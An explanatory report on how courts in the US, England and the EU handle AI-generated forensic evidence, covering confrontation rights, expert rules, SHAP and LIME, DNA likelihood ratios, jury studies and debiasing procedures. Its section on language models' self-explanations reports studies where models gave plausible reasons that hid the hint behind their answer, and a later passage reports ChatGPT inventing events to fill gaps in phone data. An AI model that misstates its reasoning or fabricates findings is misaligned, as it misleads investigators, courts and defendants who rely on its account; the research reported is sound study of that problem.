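In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment, and arranged for technical experts and lawyers to examine it in the autumn. They met in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, and mentions no vote. In early November Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, wrote that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already said that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. For now, federal judges must apply the existing rules to the witness who ran the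 AI tool.

### Can a defendant confront a machine?

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives a criminal defendant the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally cannot use a testimonial statement from someone who does not testify at trial unless that person is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. Roughly, a statement is testimonial if its main purpose was to create evidence for a prosecution. Laboratory reports prepared for trial are a common example.

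American courts generally do not treat a machine's own output as a statement of this kind, because the federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), border agents had arrested a man who claimed he was still on the Mexican side of the border. At trial the prosecution showed a Google Earth image with a pin at the coordinates of the arrest. The appeals court reasoned that a pin placed and labelled by hand would be hearsay, because a person would be claiming that the arrest happened there. But Google's software had placed this pin automatically when someone typed in the coordinates, so no person had made the claim. The pin was therefore not hearsay, and the defendant had no right to confront anyone about it. He could still have questioned the program's accuracy as a matter of authentication.

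There is also a practical argument for this approach, since nobody can cross-examine a program. The reasoning is harder to accept when the output is a judgement, such as whether two faces are similar. Developers decided what counts as similar and which photographs to train the program on. The program applies those choices automatically, and the jury may never hear from the developers.

### The analyst who did not do the work

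The rule is different when a person has put something in writing. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn laboratory certificates to prove that a powder was cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the certificates were testimonial and that the defendant had a right to question the analysts who had made them. It said the prosecution must bring its own witnesses to court, rejecting the state's argument that the defendant could have summoned the analysts himself. But it did not require everyone who had handled the sample or maintained the equipment to testify, and it accepted laws that require a defendant to ask for the analyst before trial.

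*Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) was about a blood-alcohol reading from a gas chromatograph, a machine that separates the chemicals in a sample. The analyst who had signed the report was on unpaid leave, so the prosecution called a colleague who had neither performed nor watched the test. New Mexico's highest court allowed this because, in its view, the analyst had merely copied a number from the machine. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because the analyst had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken, that its number matched the report, and that he had followed the procedure. The colleague could not answer questions about any of that, or about why the analyst was on leave. Justice Sotomayor noted in a separate opinion that the state had not offered a raw printout by itself, which might have been a different case.

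Prosecutors then tried asking the substitute for his own opinion. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who had tested suspected drugs no longer worked at the laboratory. Another analyst read her notes and report, and told the jury that in his independent opinion the items were methamphetamine and cannabis. Arizona argued that he had mentioned her work only to explain his reasoning. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because her statements supported his opinion only if they were true, so the jury was hearing them as evidence of their truth. The Court sent the case back to Arizona to consider whether her notes and report were testimonial.

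Lower courts now disagree about how far *Smith* goes. Rule 703 has long permitted an expert to rely on a colleague's testimonial report without telling the jury what it contains. Furman reports that most courts that have considered this practice appear to forbid even that, and expects the Supreme Court to settle the question.

These cases limit what a substitute analyst can say about a DNA program's output. Suppose one analyst prepares a sample, decides that it contains DNA from three people, enters that number and obtains a likelihood ratio. She then leaves the laboratory, and a colleague testifies instead. He can explain how the program works and what its ratio means. He can also take the electronic data, decide for himself how many people contributed, run the program again and defend the new result as his own. If she recorded her judgement that there were three contributors for the prosecution,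 he probably cannot tell the jury about it or use it to support his opinion. He also cannot vouch that the data came from the right tube unless he has some other way of knowing. The surest solution is for him to test the sample again, if any is left.

So the constitutional right helps defendants most when people were most involved in producing the output. If a laboratory replaced the analyst's judgement with an automatic setting, the defence would have fewer statements to challenge, even though the setting might be just as wrong.

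### England and Wales

Courts in England and Wales would probably let the colleague testify. Under section 127 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, an expert may base an opinion on a statement by someone who did the preparatory work. The party calling the expert must give notice and name that person. The other side can ask the judge to require the original analyst to testify in the interests of justice. The judge considers, among other things, the cost of calling the analyst, whether she could give relevant evidence that the expert cannot, and whether she is likely to remember the work. The defence therefore has to explain why it needs the analyst, whereas American law makes the prosecution justify her absence.

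This is cheaper and often harmless, since an analyst who tests hundreds of samples a year may not remember any particular one. But a defendant has to spot the weak point in the preparatory work before they can question the person responsible for it.

English law is stricter than American law about information that people supply to machines. Under section 129 of the same Act, if the accuracy of a machine's statement depends on such information, the court cannot accept the statement as evidence unless someone proves that the information was accurate. A face search compares templates by itself, but the name it returns is one that a police employee attached to a photograph, perhaps years earlier. If that name is wrong, a flawless comparison will still lead to the wrong person. The section does not affect the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set, and under the wider presumption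 of reliability the prosecution may not have to prove that the software itself worked.

There is no exact counterpart to Rule 702. Judges admit expert opinion on matters outside a jury's ordinary knowledge if it has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed a statutory reliability test. The government declined to legislate, and the senior judiciary put many of the Commission's factors into practice directions instead. A judge may therefore consider the quality of the expert's data, the validity of the methods, and whether the opinion properly accounts for the margin of uncertainty.

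Part 19 of the Criminal Procedure Rules adds duties for the expert personally. Experts must give the court objective and unbiased opinions, even if this hurts the side paying them, and must say when a question falls outside their expertise. Their reports must name whoever carried out any test they rely on, give that person's qualifications, and state whether the expert supervised the work. A report stating only that "the system identified the defendant" would not comply. An expert who used a program without understanding it would have to admit this or breach the duty to the court.

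### The operator, the examiner and the developer

Suppose the prosecution in the London shop theft relies on the face match itself, and calls everyone who might explain it. The operator can say which image she submitted, which library she searched, what threshold applied, and where the defendant's photograph ranked. If she kept a record of the other candidates, she can produce it. She can say she thought the match worth passing on, but not how likely it is to be correct.

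A trained facial examiner can compare the two images and describe the features that agree and differ. He can give an opinion on how strongly they support the view that both show the same person, as long as he can defend his method and his record in tests. He should also disclose whether he knew which face the software had ranked first. He cannot testify about the software's error rate just because he agrees with its result. If his opinion rests partly on the software's score, he needs evidence that the score deserves the weight he gave it.

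The developer can explain how the program turns a face into a template, what images the company trained it on, and how it performed in the company's tests. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court rejected the argument that a DNA program's source code was a witness whom the defendant could confront. The program's co-creator, Mark Perlin, had testified and faced questions. But developers usually have a financial interest in their products, and they know nothing first-hand about how a particular police force used them. They also need to give a source for their accuracy figures, which Cybercheck's founder did not do at the Ohio trial.

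These witnesses may not know how often the program errs when it searches this library at this threshold for a match to a dim still from a shop camera. Knowing that takes someone who has tested it under those conditions. If nobody has, a truthful witness will have to say under cross-examination that the error rate is unknown.

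## What counts as an adequate explanation?

A court may want a witness to explain five separate things about an output: what someone asked the tool to do, what data it used, how it works in general, why it gave this output, and how often it is wrong in cases like this one. A witness who explains one of these well can easily seem to have explained the others.

In the London shop theft, the operator asked the software for the closest faces in one library, which is not the same as asking whether the defendant is the man in the film. She and the developer could together explain the data and the general method, but it is much harder to explain why the software ranked this photograph first.

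How much a person can explain also depends on the kind of model. A points-based score might add 30 points for one fact and 20 for another, and anyone with the list of points can redo the sum. This is an interpretable model, meaning a person can follow how the inputs produced the output. Most face recognition uses a deep network, which passes the image through many layers of arithmetic involving millions of numbers set during training. Even if the developer printed all of those numbers, nobody could tell from them why two faces received a similarity score of 0.9. Language models are also deep networks, usually much larger. They generally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers.

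| What the court asks | Points-based score | Face-matching network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the request? | The form the analyst filled in | The image, library and threshold | The full prompt and earlier conversation, if anyone kept them |
| What data did it use? | The record, and the past cases behind the points | The image and library, plus training pictures if the developer lists them | The documents supplied, plus training text that is usually too vast to list |
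| How does it work in general? | Anyone can follow it | The developer can describe it | The developer can describe it |
| Why this output? | Add up the points | Only an approximate account | Only an approximate account |
| How often is it wrong in cases like this? | Test it | Test it | Test it repeatedly, because answers vary |

The simple score has no advantage in the last row. Robodebt's income averaging was easy to follow, but it still gave wrong results for hundreds of thousands of people.

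### SHAP and LIME

When nobody can tell from the model itself why it produced an output, an analyst can use a second method to explain the output afterwards. This is called a post hoc explanation. SHAP and LIME are two of the most common methods. In their general form, both change the inputs and record how the output changes.

SHAP uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose a fraud tool gives an invoice a score of 80. The invoice repeats an earlier invoice number, and the payee's bank account is new. The tool would have given the invoice a score of 10 with neither feature, 20 with only the repeated number, and 30 with only the new account. Together the two features add 70 points, but it isn't obvious how to split those points between them, because each feature adds more when the other is present.

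SHAP adds the features in every possible order and averages the points each one adds. If the repeated number comes first, it adds 10 points (from 10 to 20). If it comes second, it adds 50 (from 30 to 80). Its share is the average, 30. The new account adds 20 or 60, so its share is 40, and the two shares add up to the full 70-point increase. Ten features can be added in 3,628,800 orders, so in practice the software uses samples or mathematical shortcuts.

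LIME makes many altered copies of the record, runs the tool on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Suppose it gives almost no weight to the copy with neither feature. Removing the repeated number lowers the score from 80 to 30, and removing the new account lowers it from 80 to 20. LIME would therefore assign 50 points to the repeated number and 60 to the new account.

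Both calculations are correct. SHAP divides the difference between this invoice's score and a baseline score among the invoice's features, whereas LIME estimates how small changes to this invoice would affect its score. LIME's formula is inaccurate for invoices that differ more from this one. It would give an invoice with neither feature a score of minus 30, but the tool gives it 10.

The two methods can even disagree about which feature matters most. Suppose another tool adds 40 points to any invoice above £10,000, and it scores an invoice for £50,000. If SHAP compares this invoice with a typical one of £500, the amount gets all 40 points. If LIME tests only amounts between £45,000 and £55,000, the score never moves and the amount gets nothing. Changing SHAP's baseline can change its result just as much. An expert who shows a jury one of these charts should say which settings produced it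 and whether other reasonable settings gave a similar result. Otherwise a party could try several settings and present the chart that suits it.

These methods seem more useful for finding faults in a tool than for defending a single result. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) describes a tool that sorts recorded network traffic into normal activity and types of attack. An early version scored 0.984 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. SHAP showed that the model relied most on the time of each event. Each type of attack in the research data had been recorded in a separate session, so the time indicated the type of attack. When the researchers removed the time, the score fell to 0.662.

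### A language model's account of itself

Many language models write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users can also ask a model to explain its answer afterwards. Thorne, a computing lecturer, warns that this later explanation may be newly generated text rather than a record of what produced the answer.

Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) says reasoning can be unfaithful by including reasons that played no part in the answer or by omitting something that did. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for faithfulness. The reasoning must be enough to determine the answer, it must contain everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing it must change the answer.

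A common way to test a model's explanation is to plant a hint and check whether the explanation mentions it. In one 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to answer A to a new question, and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested models that had been trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures should not be applied to a tool that the police buy today.

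Other researchers may insert a mistake into the reasoning or replace it with meaningless filler, as *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) explains. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model can go on writing long after it has settled on an answer, but also that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) also describes faithfulness as varying with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A long calculation that a model has to write down may therefore reveal more than the reason it gives for a quick judgement.

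Suppose an analyst asks a model which of four men wrote an anonymous threat, and mentions that the detective suspects the second. The model picks the second man and cites his spelling. The analyst could correct the spelling in his messages and ask again. *Position* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers alter the factors that a model called decisive. She could also remove the remark about the detective. If the answer stays the same when the spelling is corrected but changes when the remark is removed, the model gave the wrong reason. She would need to run each version many times, since a single change could be chance. Even then, she would learn only what influenced the model, not whether spelling is a good way to identify the author of a short message.

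### Simpler models or better tests?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop using post hoc explanations to justify high-stakes decisions and should build interpretable models from the start. An explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it, but one that sometimes disagrees is wrong about some cases, and the user cannot tell which.

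One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Rudin and her colleagues found that three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately. COMPAS also shows why a person might need to know the reason for a score. After a parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, he found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment. He could not show how much it had raised his score, because the company kept the weights secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing but warned them not to base a sentence on it alone (Singh and Devi, *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, 2026).

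Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Rudin extended the argument to criminal justice in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024). They think courts have wrongly assumed that opaque models are more accurate. Criminal records contain many errors, and people are more likely to catch them if they can see how the model used each entry. They would therefore require the government to justify using any model that lawyers, judges and jurors cannot understand.

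The case for interpretable models is strongest for tools that work on records with named fields, such as age or number of convictions. It is weaker for photographs, because a list of points for each of a million pixels would be no easier to understand than a deep network. Rudin's group has built image models that compare parts of a picture with examples from training, which helps, but a jury would still have to trust the program's measure of similarity.

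Durán and colleagues (2024) defend a different approach, computational reliabilism. On this view, an expert can be justified in relying on a program without understanding its inner workings if there is good evidence that it is reliable. People already accept something similar from human experts such as face examiners, who cannot fully describe what happens in their brains when they recognise a likeness. The rules in England and Wales are broadly consistent with this view. The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code requires laboratories to validate their methods by testing them on cases with known answers under realistic conditions.

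Validation works only if the test cases resemble the real ones. Vela and Pellicer ran their tool on a recording of ordinary network traffic from their own computer, and a model with excellent test scores labelled all 111 events as attacks. Tests on the standard research data had not exposed the problem. They used SHAP to find the causes. One was a measurement that made any short recording look like a burst of activity. The corrected model classed about 87 per cent of the events as normal.

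In one project, an explanation revealed a fault that good test scores had hidden, and a realistic test revealed another that nobody had noticed from the explanations. A court therefore has reason to want both an explanation and realistic testing. If it can have only one, evidence of accuracy in similar cases seems more important, because a jury can't judge how far to trust an untested method, however clearly it is explained. When two tools are about equally accurate, though, the police seem to have little reason to choose the one that nobody can understand.

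In *David Abbott & Ors v Ministry of Defence* (2026), a civil case in the English High Court, the judge gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) explains that the judge did so because nobody could work out how the tool had obtained its results or question its workings. The law firm adds that the judgment did not analyse the point in detail, so it is unclear whether good validation studies would have saved the evidence.

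### DNA mixtures as a test case

Programs that interpret DNA mixtures fall between a simple score and a deep network. Their designers wrote the statistical model and can explain every part of it, but the programs make too many calculations for anyone to check by hand.

A forensic DNA test examines about 20 places in the genome where a short sequence repeats and the number of repeats varies between people. Everyone has two versions at each place, one from each parent. The laboratory's equipment displays each version as a peak whose height roughly reflects the amount of DNA. In a mixture, the peaks from different people overlap. Some peaks may be missing because there was too little DNA, and small false peaks can appear because of errors in copying the DNA.

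A program such as STRmix tries many thousands of combinations of people who might have produced the peaks, allowing for missing and false ones, and gives more weight to the combinations that fit better. Suppose that at one place it gives a weight of 0.8 to an unknown contributor with versions 14 and 16 (the numbers of repeats), and a weight of 0.2 to one with two copies of 14. The defendant has 14 and 16, so the figure for the proposition that he contributed is 0.8. The figure for the proposition that an unrelated person contributed also depends on how common each pair of versions is. If 4 per cent of the population have 14 and 16, and 1 per cent have two copies of 14, that figure is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.034. The likelihood ratio at this place is 0.8 divided by 0.034, or about 23.5.

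The program multiplies the ratios from different places. If two other places gave ratios of 8.5 and 5, the combined ratio would be 1,000. Real tests use more places, and the combined ratio is often in the billions.

Suppose police found the defendant by searching a DNA database, and the other evidence puts the odds that he contributed to the DNA sample at 1 to 10,000. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 1,000 gives odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9 per cent, so the DNA probably came from somebody else. If the other evidence had already put the odds at 1 to 10, the same ratio would have raised them to 100 to 1. A lawyer who told the jury that a ratio of 1,000 makes the defendant a thousand times more likely to be guilty than innocent would be committing the prosecutor's fallacy, also known as transposing the conditional. Even proof that he contributed would not prove guilt, because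 he might have touched the object on another day.

The expert can properly report the ratio as a statement about the findings, not about the defendant. Many European forensic scientists would call a ratio of 1,000 "strong support" for the proposition that he contributed to the trace. The phrase is accurate, but a juror could easily take it to mean that the defendant probably left the trace. In *R v Doheny and Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales said that a scientist should not give an opinion on how likely it is that the defendant left the stain. In a separate case that year, *R v Adams*, it disapproved of teaching jurors to combine evidence by formula. An English jury is therefore unlikely to see the multiplication above and has to use common sense to weigh the ratio with the other evidence.

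The ratio also depends heavily on what the analyst asked the program to do. She has to specify how many people contributed DNA, which may be a matter of judgement, and changing the number from three to four can change the ratio. The alternative proposition also affects it. If the alternative is that the DNA came from the defendant's brother rather than an unrelated person, the ratio may be far lower, because brothers share much of their DNA.

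The error rate is hard to measure because nobody knows the true ratio for a sample. Testers can instead use the program to compare mixtures of known origin with people who did not contribute to them. If the statistical model is right, a non-contributor should receive a ratio of 1,000 or more at most once in 1,000 comparisons on average. Many more than 100 such ratios in 100,000 comparisons would suggest a problem.

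Testing of DNA analysis software has to cover samples like the one in court. In 2016 a panel of science advisers to the US president concluded that the published studies supported these programs for mixtures of up to three people, if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 per cent of the DNA. In *Gissantaner*, the defendant's supposed share was about 7 per cent, but the federal appeals court found the testing of one such program, STRmix, sufficient and allowed the evidence.

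Two validated programs can also disagree. William Thompson (2023) examined an American case in which STRmix and a rival, TrueAllele, analysed the same DNA evidence. Both results supported the proposition that the person had not contributed, but STRmix reported a ratio of 24 and TrueAllele between 1.2 million and 16.7 million. Explaining the difference required looking at how each program had treated the faint peaks. An expert who knew only that the program had passed its tests could not have done this, so validated programs still need someone who understands the method.

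### Rights to an explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system, such as a police force, must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

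This is mostly a right to know how people used the output. A police force might satisfy it by saying that software ranked the suspect's photograph first, that an examiner agreed, and that officers then found his fingerprint. It might not have to explain why the software ranked him first. National or EU law can restrict the right, for example to protect an investigation. The right may also have little practical effect before December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk systems start to apply.

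The GDPR goes further in one respect, by entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure had used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far changes in her personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

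For the invoice that scored 80, an explanation of this kind could be that the score would have been 20 if the bank account had not been new. The business could check and contest that fact, which a SHAP share of 40 points would not help it do. But the right comes from the GDPR, and the equivalent right under the Law Enforcement Directive does not explicitly include the logic of automated decisions. A suspect therefore cannot simply rely on the ruling when challenging the police.

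### Explaining an output to a jury

An explanation that satisfies an expert may not help a juror. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) gave 897 people written expert testimony about either a fingerprint or a recorded voice. Information about error rates made people less willing to convict on the fingerprint but not on the voice comparison, which they already trusted less. People seem to have judged the error rates against their prior beliefs. This is a concern for AI evidence because jurors may start with very different ideas of what AI can do.

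Rogers and VanderPlas (2024) tested the effect of algorithms directly by varying whether an expert on bullet comparison used one and whether the testimony included pictures. Participants rated the evidence's reliability, credibility and scientific quality so highly in every version that the researchers could learn little about the algorithm's effect. Neither study had participants deliberate, and online volunteers reading a transcript may behave differently from jurors in a criminal trial.

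PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on AI in law enforcement, is using mock trials to examine this. Northumbria University's *Pathbreaking mock trials to test how AI evidence affects justice* announced that the trials would cover Scotland as well as England and Wales. To prepare, the team asked experts in policing, the AI industry, law, psychology and linguistics to criticise its scenarios. The experts kept returning to how the police gathered the evidence, who supervised them and what they disclosed, although the team had expected the hardest questions to be about algorithms. A long argument about the software might distract a jury from a weak investigation.

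The experts also thought a jury would trust some uses of AI more than others. They were more comfortable with transcription, which anyone can check against the recording, than with a search for an object based on a witness's description, because any mistake in the description carries over to the result. They wanted each police force to have its testing records ready before a trial, and doubted that operators could explain how a tool works. They also warned that jurors may invent their own explanations when something is missing, such as camera footage. The mock trials are meant to test these informed guesses about juries. PROBabLE Futures has held the first but has not yet reported what the jury thought of the evidence.

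Chen's *AI in Court* describes mock trials in New Zealand in which three High Court judges in different cities heard the same invented drugs case. In the case, police had used a fictional tool called TraceLex to link a dealer's dark web posts to two Reddit accounts by their writing style, and relied on the result to get a surveillance warrant. The manufacturer kept the tool's method secret, so the expert witness had to guess how it worked.

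The expert could cite only three small tests, which were also invented for the exercise. TraceLex identified all eight academic researchers from their writing, seven of ten members of a rugby league group chat, and two of twelve police recruits from their essays. Its success therefore varied widely with the kind of writing, and nobody had tested it on advertisements for drugs. It also gave confidence scores that looked like percentages but were not.

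Two judges ruled that the police had obtained the evidence unlawfully but admitted it anyway, under a New Zealand law that has judges balance the breach against factors such as the seriousness of the offence. The third found nothing unlawful. The audiences split evenly on whether to admit the evidence at two of the trials, while at the other 90 per cent voted to exclude it, perhaps partly because of the judge's influence. An intelligence analyst had reviewed the match before the police acted on it, which counted in their favour. Chen questions how much such a review is worth if the reviewer is not an expert.

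## How should the work be divided so that the conclusion is the analyst's own?

An analyst who has nothing but the tool's output can only repeat it or refuse to. To reach her own conclusion, she needs something else to examine, such as separate evidence, the source material behind a flag, or a measurement she is trained to interpret.

### Leads, flags and measurements

When the face match in the London shop theft is only a lead, the prosecution builds its case on what the police find afterwards. If a fingerprint examiner matches a print on the till to the suspect, the examiner can defend that comparison in court without mentioning the face match. But the software determined whom the police investigated, and officers who already have a suspect may stop looking for anyone else.

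Other tools flag a particular message, picture or payment and let the analyst open it. A program that searches 50,000 company emails might flag one in which a director asks a supplier to backdate an invoice. The analyst can read that email and the ones around it, then tell the court what they say and who sent them. She doesn't need to explain why the program chose it, but she still depends on the program for everything she didn't read. If the director withdrew the request by text message an hour later and the program missed it, she could describe the email accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion about the director.

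Some outputs, such as a likelihood ratio from a DNA mixture, are measurements that nobody can check by looking. A qualified examiner has to interpret the number, and should first ask what its designers meant it for. *Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation* points out that developers of fingerprint-search programs designed their scores mainly to select candidates, not to express the strength of evidence. The Netherlands Forensic Institute has tested ways to convert these scores into likelihood ratios. Roughly, researchers divide how often a score occurs when two prints come from the same finger by how often it occurs when they come from different fingers. To use invented figures, if a score occurred in 6 per cent of same-finger comparisons and 0.03 per cent of different-finger comparisons, the ratio would be 200.

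The examiner can defend her choice of method, the quality of the print she put in, and her explanation of the ratio. She can also say whether the test prints resembled the one in the case. But the program calculates the ratio, so she needs validation results to support it.

### CHARLIE

The forensic institute of the civil police in Brazil's Federal District built Charlie to extract facts from large collections of reports. *CHARLIE* (Carneiro, Meirelles and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system links each fact to its source. Its language model runs on the institute's own computers, so no case material goes to an outside company.

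Suppose analysts want the date, place, type of collision and severity of injury from 2,000 accident reports. Charlie turns this request into 8,000 questions, one for each fact in each report. The software has already cut the reports into overlapping passages of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, it finds the 100 passages closest in meaning, and a second model narrows them to 25. The language model answers from those, and is supposed to leave a blank instead of guessing if it finds no answer. Charlie puts the answers in a table with links to the original documents, checks the table for gaps and inconsistencies, and writes a summary. It also keeps a log of these steps.

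An analyst can therefore compare any entry with the text it links to. The developers regard the original report as the evidence and Charlie's table as a way to find things in it. They do not claim to explain why the language model gave a particular answer. They also admit that the search may miss a relevant passage, so Charlie can leave a blank when the report contains the answer, and the links do not help an analyst notice a passage that Charlie never retrieved.

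Carneiro and colleagues evaluated Charlie by describing two uses. The institute has used it to find dangerous stretches of road for four years of annual reports on traffic accidents, each covering about 2,000 cases. The institute has also used Charlie to look for patterns in femicides (killings of women because of their gender), such as the weapons used and the relationship between victim and offender. The developers call these results qualitative and give no error rate or comparison with a person reading the same reports.

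The case studies report that analysts review all outputs before official use, but not how anyone reviews thousands of entries or how many mistakes the reviewers have found. The institute could test Charlie's accuracy by having analysts read a random sample of reports without seeing its answers, then comparing the two. Until it does, the case studies show that a police laboratory can run such a system and finds it useful, but not that its entries are accurate. One wrong entry could mislead a prosecutor about a particular defendant, even though a few would hardly change a map of dangerous roads.

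### What investigators asked for

*Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with twelve investigators at one British agency for which the researchers were designing a tool. All twelve worked on the same type of crime, which the researchers kept confidential. The agency did not allow recordings, so the findings come from the interviewers' notes.

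The investigators had an enormous amount of material to review, and some of it was distressing. They wanted a tool that would reduce how much they had to process by hand, but they expected a person to assess the results. They asked for a summary report that explained each output and pointed to the main items to review. One thought a confidence score would help people trust the tool, wanted to be able to make decisions manually, and preferred a tool that indicated when its output was uncertain. Another would rather wait longer for a more accurate answer.

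Some of these wishes conflict. An investigator who leaves distressing files to the software doesn't have to see them, but then she can't tell a court what they show. The researchers also trained several models to detect the same behaviour, to make the system less likely to miss it. If any one of those models can raise a flag, the system will probably produce more false positives. One investigator had already complained about false positives in an existing tool.

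The interviews are good evidence of what this small group wanted, but not of whether the features would lead to better decisions. Confidence scores give some reason for worry. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, assigned scores to faces at random and found that people rated the faces with higher scores as more similar to the culprit, but the scores did not affect whom they finally chose.

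### Judging before seeing the output

A simple safeguard is for the analyst to record her own judgement before she sees the tool's, so that any later change of mind is visible. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a computer's prediction. Only a minority changed their answers. The order may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers had also told them that the program was right just 68 per cent of the time. Sticking to a first answer is an improvement only if that answer was good.

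Forensic scientists have developed a stricter version of this idea, partly because of an error in 2004, when the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. A government inquiry found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. After seeing Mayfield's clear print, the examiners had begun to find its features in the blurred one from Madrid. The FBI's laboratory later put more emphasis on working in one direction, from the evidence to the suspect, as Itiel Dror notes in *Biased and Biasing* (2025).

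*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson, Meissner and four colleagues, 2015) proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first studies the crime-scene print alone, marks its features and records how confident she is about each one. Only then does she see the suspect's print. An earlier procedure had let examiners revise their first analysis as often as they liked if they documented the changes. The paper objected that documentation makes bias easier to see but does not prevent it. It suggested limiting the number of changes, or letting examiners add features but not delete them. If an examiner wanted to change a judgement she had recorded with high confidence, a second examiner could review it blind, or the laboratory could forbid the change.

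*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the method to expert decisions in general. Experts using this version avoid irrelevant information altogether. They then start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant, as *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains. The operator in the shop theft could follow it by describing the face in the film before opening the candidate list. She might note the shape of the ear, a scar, and the parts too blurred to use.

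She could then view the candidates in random order, with their scores hidden, so that she has to compare the faces instead of deferring to the ranking. Stewart and Kukucka describe an earlier fingerprint experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled the candidate lists. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding some faces of people who could not have committed the crime, for example because they were already dead. An examiner who picks one of those has certainly made a mistake, which might go unnoticed in an ordinary list, where everyone is a potential suspect.

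Hiding the scores makes the examiner more independent, but it also withholds a ranking that is useful if the program is good. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (Swofford and Champod, 2021) cites a review of 136 studies, mostly outside forensic science, in which statistical methods were on average about 10 per cent more accurate than expert judgement. The sensible compromise is to show the examiner the score after she has recorded her decision, and to keep both results along with any change she makes.

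Some forces might also require analysts to write down their reasons. This is meant to stop them from approving a match with a click, and it gives the defence something specific to question. An analyst can still invent good reasons for a decision she made by glancing at a score. Requiring her to record the differences between the two faces on the form, as well as the similarities, would make that harder.

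Letting the tool abstain is meant to stop a weak guess from looking like a finding. Sudhakaran and Kshetri (2026), in *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators*, asked ChatGPT to reconstruct someone's activity from incomplete phone data. It filled the gaps with made-up events, whereas a human investigator marked them as gaps. The study used only about 20 cases or prompts, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. When a tool does abstain, a busy analyst may read the blank as proof that there was nothing to find.

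Finally, a second examiner can repeat the work without knowing the first result. In *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, Gibb and Riemen (2023) explain that a junior examiner in a police fingerprint office may not dare to contradict a respected senior one, and that a casual remark that a match is easy can influence whoever checks it. Hiding the first examiner's name and notes may not be enough. If the office sends only matches for checking, the second examiner can guess the result just from receiving the case. The office could mix in some cases where the first examiner found no match. It should also hide the software's ranking from both examiners, or they could agree only because they saw the same list.

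The evidence that irrelevant information biases people is much stronger than the evidence that these procedures protect them. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) found that controlling the order of information did not reduce bias in criminal risk assessments. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who had both worked on the expanded method, questioned whether the test was valid. In their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere still called the method promising. Their result may not apply to fingerprints or faces, because assessing a person's risk from a case file is a very different task. In a pilot study of crime-scene photographs, *AI as a decision support tool in forensic image analysis*, experts made their own analyses first, but the researchers warned that AI results might still influence later analyses.

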